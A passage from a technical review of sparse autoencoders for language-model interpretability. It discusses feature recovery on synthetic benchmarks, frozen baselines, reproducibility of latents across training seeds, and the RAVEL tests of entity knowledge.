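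No other method could recover these strengths from the activation alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. The model lost this information when it superposed the features, before the SAE was applied.

Cui and colleagues prove that the simplified SAE recovers all the true features in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost no token has more than one active feature. The proof requires the overlaps between superposed directions to be zero or negative, so that ReLU removes all interference, as it did for the three directions 120° apart. Released SAEs use between ten and a few hundred latents per token, which suggests that real activations are far from this limit. The theorem does not cover SAEs with biases or thresholds, which can suppress weak interference.

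Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, reached a more favorable result under different assumptions:

- Each activation combines only a few features, with non-negative strengths.
- No feature's average strength when active is close to zero.
- The features' directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Any two features rarely occur together. Among the tokens where one is active, the share where the other is also active must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

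If two dictionaries of the same size meet these conditions and produce the same activations, they must contain essentially the same features. With 10,000 features, the last condition limits the overlap to far below 1%, but the animal feature is active on 100% of the tokens where the dog feature is. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the hierarchies that cause absorption.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues also proved that a simplified version of their training method finds the features in data generated from such a model. The full method, *Group Bias Adaptation*, divides the latents into groups, gives each group a target activation frequency, and adjusts each latent's bias until the latent is active about that often.

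Whether this works can depend on the target frequencies chosen. The October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues describes an experiment with 128 known features in 42 dimensions and an SAE with 8,192 latents. Half the samples combined three features and half combined 20, so each feature was active on about 9% of samples. A feature counted as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more with it.

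| Method | Setting | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 active latents | 98.4% |
| TopK | 30 active latents | 24.2% |
| TopK | 50 active latents | 23.4% |
| Group Bias Adaptation | Target frequencies from 0.1% to 50% | 100% |
| Group Bias Adaptation | Target frequencies from 0.1% to 1% | 3.9% |

The narrow range failed because it left out the true frequency of 9%. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing a wide range. TopK doesn't offer this option, because the developer has to set a single number of active latents, and nobody knows the right number for a language model.

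### A test with 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested recovery with far more features per dimension. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these features, with strengths that varied moderately around 1. In one version, all features were equally common. In the other, feature frequencies imitated the long tail of real data, ranging from about one activation in 16 for the most common feature to about one in 300,000 for the rarest.

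They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations and gave each the correct width and L0. They then measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest latent.

| Version | Design | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal frequencies | TopK | not stated | 99.9% |
| Equal frequencies | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.67 | almost none |
| Varied frequencies | TopK | about 0.71 | 43% |
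| Varied frequencies | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.71 | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 at a cosine similarity above 0.8. When their frequencies varied, TopK recovered about five times as many features as the other designs. The four SAEs would have looked equivalent on reconstruction alone, because they explained about the same share of the variance.

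Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its fixed number of active latents, which limits the alternative solutions that training can find. TopK's advantage may also depend on setting that number correctly, since its feature recovery collapsed in the survey's example when the number was too high.

These recovery rates only measure whether decoder directions match. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains how an SAE latent can learn the correct direction for a feature but almost never activate for it, because TopK keeps selecting other latents. Absorption is a milder case of the same problem. A matching direction is therefore stronger evidence that the feature was found if the latent is also active on the right tokens.

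### Why squared error favors frequent features

With varied frequencies, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Squared error explains why. If an SAE leaves out a feature that has strength s and appears with probability p, its average squared error rises by about

p × s²

If the most common and rarest features in this test are equally strong, leaving out the most common one adds about 20,000 times as much reconstruction error. A latent is also trained only on samples where it is active, so one that starts to match a rare feature has few samples on which to improve.

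The same formula shows how an SAE can explain 71% of the variance while recovering 7–9% of the features. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the variance, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore miss the rarest half and still explain over 99% of the variance.

Matryoshka training shifted recovery slightly toward features of middling frequency, but missed some of the most common ones.

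### Was the test too hard?

This test is unusually crowded. Suppose that 20 features are active with a strength of 1. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 0.1, so reading along the direction of an inactive feature gives a random value with a typical size of

√20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45

About 1.3% of such readings exceed 1, which comes to about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features. An SAE's encoder starts from readings like these, so even with the true directions it would often classify inactive features as active.

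A language model's activations have many more dimensions. If 100 features were active at once in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the typical interference would be about 0.21, and readings above 1 would be very rare. This comparison is rough because the number of active features is unknown. Still, it suggests that the near-zero recovery rates may not apply to language models.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test could only be harder, because the features in their test were independent and real features are correlated. Correlation does cause absorption and hedging, but a realistic test could still be easier overall if it also has less interference.

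### A larger benchmark with related features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds artificial activations with more of the structure researchers expect in language models. The activations contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The most common feature appears in 40% of activations and the rarest in 0.05%. Two thirds of the features are arranged in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" would require "dog" and "dog" would require "animal". Features with the same parent are never active together, and random correlations also link features across the whole set.

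Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they believe that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. They scored each latent on how well its direction matched a true feature and on how accurately it detected its closest feature, measured by F1.

The best design was Matryoshka, with an F1 of about 0.88, although its reconstructions were poor. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences but produce more false alarms.

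Matching Pursuit showed the opposite pattern. This design chooses latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. It had the highest explained variance but scored poorly on both measures of recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, explained variance fell for every other design but rose for Matching Pursuit, while its recovery got worse. They conclude that its stronger search exploits accidental overlaps between directions. Bricken and colleagues had worried about a similar risk when they chose a simple encoder.

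Making the features more strongly correlated raised explained variance but slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if latents were merging features that occur together.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active latents, TopK had an explained variance of 0.90 and an average similarity of 0.64 between each true feature and its closest latent. Matryoshka came last on both, at 0.77 and 0.31. The two teams measured recovery differently, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, and Korznikov and colleagues kept the training settings from their smaller test, so it is unclear which design would recover the most features if each were tuned separately.

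### How closely do artificial data resemble a language model?

In both tests, every feature is a single fixed direction, so the superposition hypothesis is true by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a best case, and argue that a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. Failures in these tests counter a common defense of SAEs, that they do poorly only because real features are not linear.

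The benchmark also reproduces several results from language models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on other tests despite poor reconstruction, SAE latents are worse detectors than supervised classifiers, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well. These similarities make the benchmark more credible, but other kinds of artificial data might reproduce them too.

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or how deep their hierarchies go, so the benchmark's settings for these are guesses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include. The benchmark's recovery rates therefore can't be used as estimates for Gemma Scope or any other suite, but they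 do show that explained variance can stay the same, or even rise, while recovery gets worse.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked a different question: would the usual scores drop if an SAE could not learn its directions freely? They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines, each with part of the SAE held at or near its random starting values:

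- **Frozen decoder:** The decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder learns which of them to use and how strongly.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder directions are random and never change, so chance largely determines which tokens activate each latent. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

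If the scores depend on learned features, full training should give much higher scores. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. "Probing" is the sparse probing test with one or five latents, and "editing" is the RAVEL test.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
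|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' summary, the baselines score 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single baseline does as well as this suggests, because the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder comes close to full training on probing but is far behind on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches full training on editing but is six points behind on probing.

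### How random parts can score well

A frozen decoder offers many directions to choose from. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) isolates the effect of this choice in vectors that describe satellite images. On one set of vectors, choosing 16 of 1,024 random directions separately for each vector explained 78% of the variance, while the first 16 principal components, which are the same for every vector, explained 70%. Training the directions still helped a lot. On a second set, a frozen decoder left 47% of the variance unexplained, while a trained SAE left 8.4%.

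Probing has a similar weakness. It uses only the latents that best predict each concept, and among 73,728 latents some will track the concept by chance. A high score therefore shows that the dictionary contains a useful detector, but not that the dictionary learned the concept during training.

The baselines' interpretability is harder to dismiss, because Korznikov and colleagues chose 200 latents at random rather than picking the best ones. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This is probably because texts with similar meanings have similar activations, so the texts whose activations lie furthest along a random direction often have something in common. The baselines' latents included ones described as representing deadlines and future events, measurements and quantities, and kindness.

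Another control is to train the SAE fully, but on a language model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applies this control to Pythia models of many sizes by replacing their weights with random numbers. In many settings, SAEs for the random models had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for the trained ones. An untrained transformer still receives real text and passes on information about which tokens it contains. This can be enough to produce latents that a person can describe, even though they give no information about what a model learned in training.

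### Is a soft-frozen decoder really random?

The soft-frozen decoder has the best reconstruction and editing scores of the three baselines, but it also has the most freedom to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent's similarity to a true feature can therefore be almost 30 times that of a random direction, and its encoder is free to learn to detect that feature accurately.

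Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out a close match, with a similarity of 0.8 or more, but a partial match of around 0.6 is still possible. When they raised the required similarity with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The tighter restriction therefore reduced the probing and editing scores less than it reduced explained variance. Even at 0.95, a latent can have a component of 0.31 along a true feature, about 15 times the typical chance value.

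The baseline came from the idea that ordinary SAEs also hardly move their directions. Korznikov and colleagues observed that a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions were still near their starting points. The directions can move much further later in training. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), unrestricted decoder directions ended training with a median similarity of only 0.23 to their starting points. In a soft-frozen SAE the median was 0.80, the lowest similarity allowed, so about half or more of the latents had moved as far as they could.

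The same paper uses a measure based on deleting latents to compare SAEs. The trained SAE scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one but only 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one, in which the encoder trains freely but the decoder is constrained. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from the encoder. The result also depended on how tightly the decoder was constrained, so a small gap to one soft-frozen baseline is hard to interpret by itself.

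### Which scores separate trained SAEs from frozen ones?

Korznikov and colleagues also tested layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, and checked each difference for statistical significance. Fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing with one latent in 21 of them and at editing in 20. With only three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

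Some of the editing scores are close because the test barely separates trained SAEs from failed ones. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama-3-8B failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and a probing accuracy of exactly 50%, but still scored 0.485 on editing. Fully trained SAEs at that layer scored about 0.53, so a baseline that scores 0.49 is close to both a trained SAE and a failed one. The result for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is more informative, because scores there ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, with the soft-frozen decoder at the top of the range.

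Tests of single latents may underestimate SAEs, because an SAE may represent a feature with a group of latents. Consistent with this, the gap between full training and the best baseline in the table above widens from three points with one latent to five points with five. Korznikov and colleagues consider this too small to support the argument. They add that researchers usually label, delete and adjust latents one at a time, so a feature that exists only as a group would undermine those uses.

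They also argue that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to language models, because frozen TopK SAEs score nearly as well as trained ones there too. This argument is weak because if the usual scores cannot detect whether an SAE has found the true features, they also cannot show that TopK has failed to find them.

More specific tests show clearer differences. Shi and colleagues report that a frozen decoder is much worse than trained dictionaries for controlling GPT-2 with a few latents on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers have identified which parts of the model handle this task, so they know what information the latents should contain. Shi and colleagues also note that SAEs for trained and random transformers differ greatly in chess, where the board position determines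 the correct answers.

Standard benchmarks can be unreliable even without frozen baselines. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) finds that some scores fall over the course of an SAE's training.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE and reporting the gap on each measure separately. In their experiments, each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. Users of a pretrained suite would have to train the baselines themselves, matching the suite's width, L0 and training text, but not all of that text is public.

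## Do the latents belong to the model or to the training run?

If an SAE finds the features that a language model uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Researchers test this by repeating the training run with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights, and counting the latents that both SAEs share.

### Matching latents from two runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 17 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,004 in another. Most studies look for pairs whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity, and count a latent as shared if the similarity is at least 0.7. They differ in whether two latents may have the same partner. Suppose runs A and B have two latents each, with these similarities:

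| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

B1 is the closest partner of both A1 and A2, so both count as shared if partners can repeat. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to give each latent its own partner while maximizing the total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a total of 1.15 compared with 1.10 for the alternative, and only A1 counts as shared. The choice often matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two rules gave nearly identical sets of matches.

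Some similarity arises by chance. Among m random directions in n dimensions, the one closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity of roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

which is about 0.19 for 8,192 latents and 512 dimensions. A cutoff of 0.7 is far above that. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by rotating one of two real dictionaries at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. No pair then reached 0.7.

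If a model has one set of features and every training run recovers all of it, the runs should learn the same latents. If their latents differ, at least one run has not recovered the full set. A latent that appears in only one run can still be genuine, because the SAE may be too narrow to hold every feature. Matching latents don't prove that the runs found the model's features, because two runs can share an error. In the earlier example of absorption, the training loss favors a latent for "dog plus animal" whatever the seed.

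Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial data to compare agreement between training runs with recovery of the true features. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the average one-to-one similarity was 0.95 between latents and true features but 0.77 between runs, because the spare latents differed. With 800 true features and 80 latents, it was 0.75 between latents and true features and 0.60 between runs. They recommend reporting agreement alongside reconstruction and sparsity, but warn that a consistent dictionary can still give unfaithful explanations.

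### How many latents recur?

The best-known result comes from Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which first appeared in January 2025. They trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as shared only if one-to-one matching selected the same partner by encoder and by decoder directions, and both similarities exceeded 0.7. By this strict test, two SAEs with 32K latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131K latents, the share was 30%.

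Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds for the Pythia MLP, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a judge using that description was right 86.5% of the time. Its nearest equivalent in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the model's features.

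Song and colleagues report an average one-to-one similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16K latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, using the training settings that gave the highest agreement. This does not contradict the 42%, which is the share of latents above a cutoff rather than an average, and comes from a different site and width. Even with these settings, agreement depended on how often a latent was active, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent.

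Better reconstruction often goes with lower agreement. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several designs on Pythia-160M with about 32 active latents per token:

| Design | Explained variance | One-to-one similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Matryoshka | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.96 | 0.51 |

Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same trade-off within TopK SAEs. When they raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80, explained variance rose from 0.86 to 0.90, but the share of latents that almost never recurred rose from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more reproducible than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. They attributed the low average reproducibility of their ReLU SAEs to a large group of rarely active latents.

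### Reconstruction converges first

Two papers at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 report that reconstruction stops improving long before the latents settle. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss leveled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At that point, the decoders of different runs were no more alike than random dictionaries. The average closest-match similarity between runs' decoders kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level.

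In layer 21 of Pythia-410M, SAEs of every width tested reached a similarity of 4.3 to 4.7 times chance when trained long enough. The chance level is lower in a space with more dimensions, so these multiples do not mean that the Pythia SAEs agreed better. If the chance level were 0.12, 4.5 times chance would be a similarity of 0.54.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise describes runs in which reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised the similarity, but it took even longer to reach agreement on which tokens activate a latent and what the latent does. High similarity early in training can also be misleading. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of runs without restarts.

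Most SAE training uses each activation once, so the practical question is how many tokens to use. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For a ReLU SAE with 16K latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was 0.993 with 5 million tokens and 0.995 with 500 million. Scores on this measure are almost always close to 1, and this small gap means that the SAE trained on 5 million tokens left roughly 40% more loss unrecovered (0.007 against 0.005). Reproducibility changed far more. The table gives the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test against the 500-million-token SAE.

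| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Even with 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents. Most latents therefore had a recognizable counterpart long before their directions agreed closely.

This experiment varies the amount of data rather than the seed, and the runs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same position in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated. If the runs did share starting weights, agreement between independent seeds could be lower than the table suggests.

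Training on more data does not remove the problem entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs for GPT-2 on 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of latents that almost never recurred leveled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same latents as the data grow. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that only one dictionary minimizes the loss. Nobody has shown that the second assumption holds for language models.

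Differences in training may also explain why published figures differ so much. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents recurred in all three TopK runs after a billion tokens, with 64 latents active at a time. With 256 active, only 3% did. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that, for the same layer, fewer than 10% of decoder directions had a close match and fewer than 2% of latents passed the strict test.

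A penalty on large weights raised Jedryszek and Crook's strict figure to about 35% of the surviving latents, but it also killed most of them. At the lowest L0, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test an ordinary SAE of that size.

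### Different latents in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the latents that fail to recur across training runs are neither very important nor pure noise. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16K latents on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, and estimated how often each latent reappears in another run. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

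Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable and unstable latents. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents are active less often, but deleting the stable latents still reduced explained variance and worsened the model's predictions far more. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

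Two runs can also represent the same part of the activation with different latents. Suppose that one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔)

The highest similarity between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 0.67, so none counts as shared. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space. In GPT-2, the main directions of one run's unstable latents also captured most of the space spanned by another run's unstable latents.

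Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial features. When 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane, latents for the other 80 recurred in almost every run, while latents for the 20 recurred in about a quarter. They do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a language model. As described earlier, massive activations also cause some latents to vary with the seed.

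The evidence for shared subspaces in GPT-2 is also weaker than it seems, because the unstable latents effectively span about 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions, and subspaces that large overlap heavily by chance. Delisle and Tan measured the overlap between runs for a cluster of latents in each of nine models, on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-2 the overlap was 0.68, compared with 0.59 expected by chance. The difference was larger in Llama-3.1-8B (0.60, compared with 0.31 by chance) and Qwen-2.5-7B (0.36, compared with 0.04).

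The stable latents can be reused. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It scored slightly higher on interpretability and probing but slightly lower on two tests that delete latents.

Latents with matching directions can still have different effects, because their encoders may respond to different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in two image models by deleting a latent and, separately, its one-to-one match from another run. Li counted the effects as equivalent if they differed by at most half the size of the first latent's effect. Depending on the model, layer and width, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random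 decoder directions. The shares may differ for language models, which Li did not test.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Interpretability scores cannot show whether a latent reflects something the model learned, because SAEs for Pythia models with random weights often score about as well as SAEs for trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that the scores for trained and random models overlapped for Pythia-6.9B, but that the random versions of the smallest models scored lower.

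The scores did fall to near chance in another control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A random transformer can therefore yield describable latents as long as each token always has the same input vector.

The paper states that some SAE latents in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, and it calls the usual scores useful but insufficient. It also reports a difference that those scores do not capture. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The paper leaves open why random networks produce latents that are so easy to describe.

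Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds distinguishes trained models from randomly initialized ones better than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, but many latents still had high interpretability scores.

### What one released seed can show

Someone who downloads a single SAE can trust its measured reconstruction quality, which hardly depends on the seed. In *Beyond SAEs*, explained variance typically varied by no more than 0.02 between runs. A latent that reliably detects something on new text also works as a detector even if another run would not have found it. But if the SAE has no latent for a concept, that is poor evidence that the model does not represent it.

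A latent's chance of recurring in another training run depends on the SAE suite. In the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained for Gemma 2 2B, 48% to 68% of latents were stable and at most about 4% were unstable, depending on layer and width. These figures may not apply to Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU and different training data. DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similar latents in two of its layers may partly reflect shared starting weights.

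Lim and colleagues estimated a latent's stability from one run by combining six simple statistics, such as how often the latent is active and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the combined score ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction is to its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE. Latents with closer neighbors recurred more often, contrary to what they expected.

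The tests covered only TopK SAEs for small models, and the runs in each set used the same data order, which probably makes latents easier to match. For most released suites, the prediction is therefore a way to choose which latents to examine first. Supporting the claim that the language model itself uses a particular latent's direction requires a second training run and an experiment showing that the matching latents have the same effect on the model.

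## How much knowledge about particular entities survives?

*Entity-specific information* is what a language model stores about a particular person, place or work, beyond what it stores about things of that type. Examples include a scientist's birth year, the director of a film and the location of a town. A model needs this kind of information to name a river that runs through Lyon, because the fact that Lyon is a French city is not enough.

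Splicing a single SAE into the smaller Gemma 2 models lowered their MMLU scores by five to six points, so some knowledge is evidently lost. But MMLU tests reasoning as well as factual knowledge, and the scores don't show which facts were lost.

The damage should depend heavily on how well the SAE reconstructs the last token of an entity's name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced how Gemma 2 answers questions about songs, films, cities and basketball players. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name into its last token. Later heads extract the requested fact from that token and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. If the SAE reconstructs the token badly before the later heads have read it, the fact may be lost.

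### Why entities are a hard case

An SAE can reconstruct most of an entity's activation and still lose its identity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation on "Lyon" is a sum of four perpendicular directions:

| Direction | Strength | Squared strength |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 8 | 64 |
| City | 4 | 16 |
| France | 4 | 16 |
| Lyon in particular | 2 | 4 |

An SAE with latents for only the top three directions captures 96 of the 100 units of squared length, but it gives "Marseille" the same reconstruction. The model could still use that reconstruction to predict which country the city is in, but not which city the text is about.

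Correcting this would reduce the training loss only slightly, because any one entity is rare. Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data that SAEs learn mostly the frequent features.

Entities are also numerous. One test set described below contains 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates, and giving each one its own latent would use 27% of an SAE with 16,384 latents.

However, an SAE doesn't need a separate latent for every entity. It could represent Lyon by combining, for example, latents for France, rivers and silk. There are 161,700 ways to choose three latents out of 100, so a modest number of shared latents could distinguish many entities. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much knowledge about particular entities survives.

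### Changing a city's country but not its continent

Most of the evidence comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether interpretability methods can separate the facts a model stores about an entity. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type of entity has several attributes, such as a city's country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

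The test, called an interchange intervention, copies selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris", as described earlier. If the latents encode a city's country, the model should complete "Paris is in the country of" with Japan, but still complete "Paris is in the continent of" with Europe.

The answers contradict each other on purpose. If the model stores country and continent separately and the latents respect that separation, both checks should succeed. The scores are

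cause = share of prompts about the target attribute that get the new answer

isolation = share of prompts about other attributes that keep the old answer

disentangle = (cause + isolation) / 2

An intervention that changes nothing has an isolation score of 100% and a cause score near zero, so the baseline disentangle score is about 50%. A score of 100% may be impossible, since even supervised methods could not fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, in Llama2-7B.

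Huang and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on Wikipedia sentences about the entities. It scored 48.6% on entities held out from training, compared with 52.2% for individual neurons and 60.1% for the best supervised method. The comparison with neurons was somewhat unfair to the SAE, because they selected the neurons by training directly on interchange interventions but selected the latents with a simple classifier.

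RAVEL is also a limited test of entity-specific information. Many cities share a country, so a latent for France is enough to pass the country part of the test for French cities. The SAE in the invented example could do well on country and continent even though it cannot distinguish Lyon from Marseille.

### Four open SAEs for GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, applied the test to publicly available SAEs. Because GPT-2 small recalls few facts correctly, they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept only cities whose country and continent the model got right. They also dropped cities whose names take more than one token, which left 40. Pairing these gave 1,600 interventions on country and 1,600 on continent, of which they reserved 20% for testing.

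They compared a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a standard SAE with an L1 penalty by Joseph Bloom, and two end-to-end SAEs from the research group Apollo. One Apollo SAE was trained to preserve the model's predictions, and the other to preserve the activations in later layers as well. For each SAE, Chaudhary and Geiger trained a mask that decides which latents to copy:

new value = (1 − m) × value for the first city + m × value for the second city

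Each latent has its own mask value m, which training pushes toward 0 or 1. Training the mask on the same kind of intervention as the test gives every SAE a good chance of doing well.

The baseline applies the same kind of mask to neurons, which here are the individual coordinates of the residual stream. The skyline, or upper reference point, is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labeled interventions to learn new directions that separate the two attributes. The table gives disentangle scores in percent, first for changing the country and then for changing the continent.

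| Units copied | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 |
| Neurons | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 |
| Apollo SAE, predictions only | 54 / 52 | 44 / 39 |
| Apollo SAE, predictions and later layers | 59 / 57 | 44 / 40 |

The OpenAI SAE roughly matched the neurons, and the other three SAEs did worse. The high DAS scores show that GPT-2 represents the two attributes in separable directions, so a lack of separation in the model does not explain the SAEs' scores.

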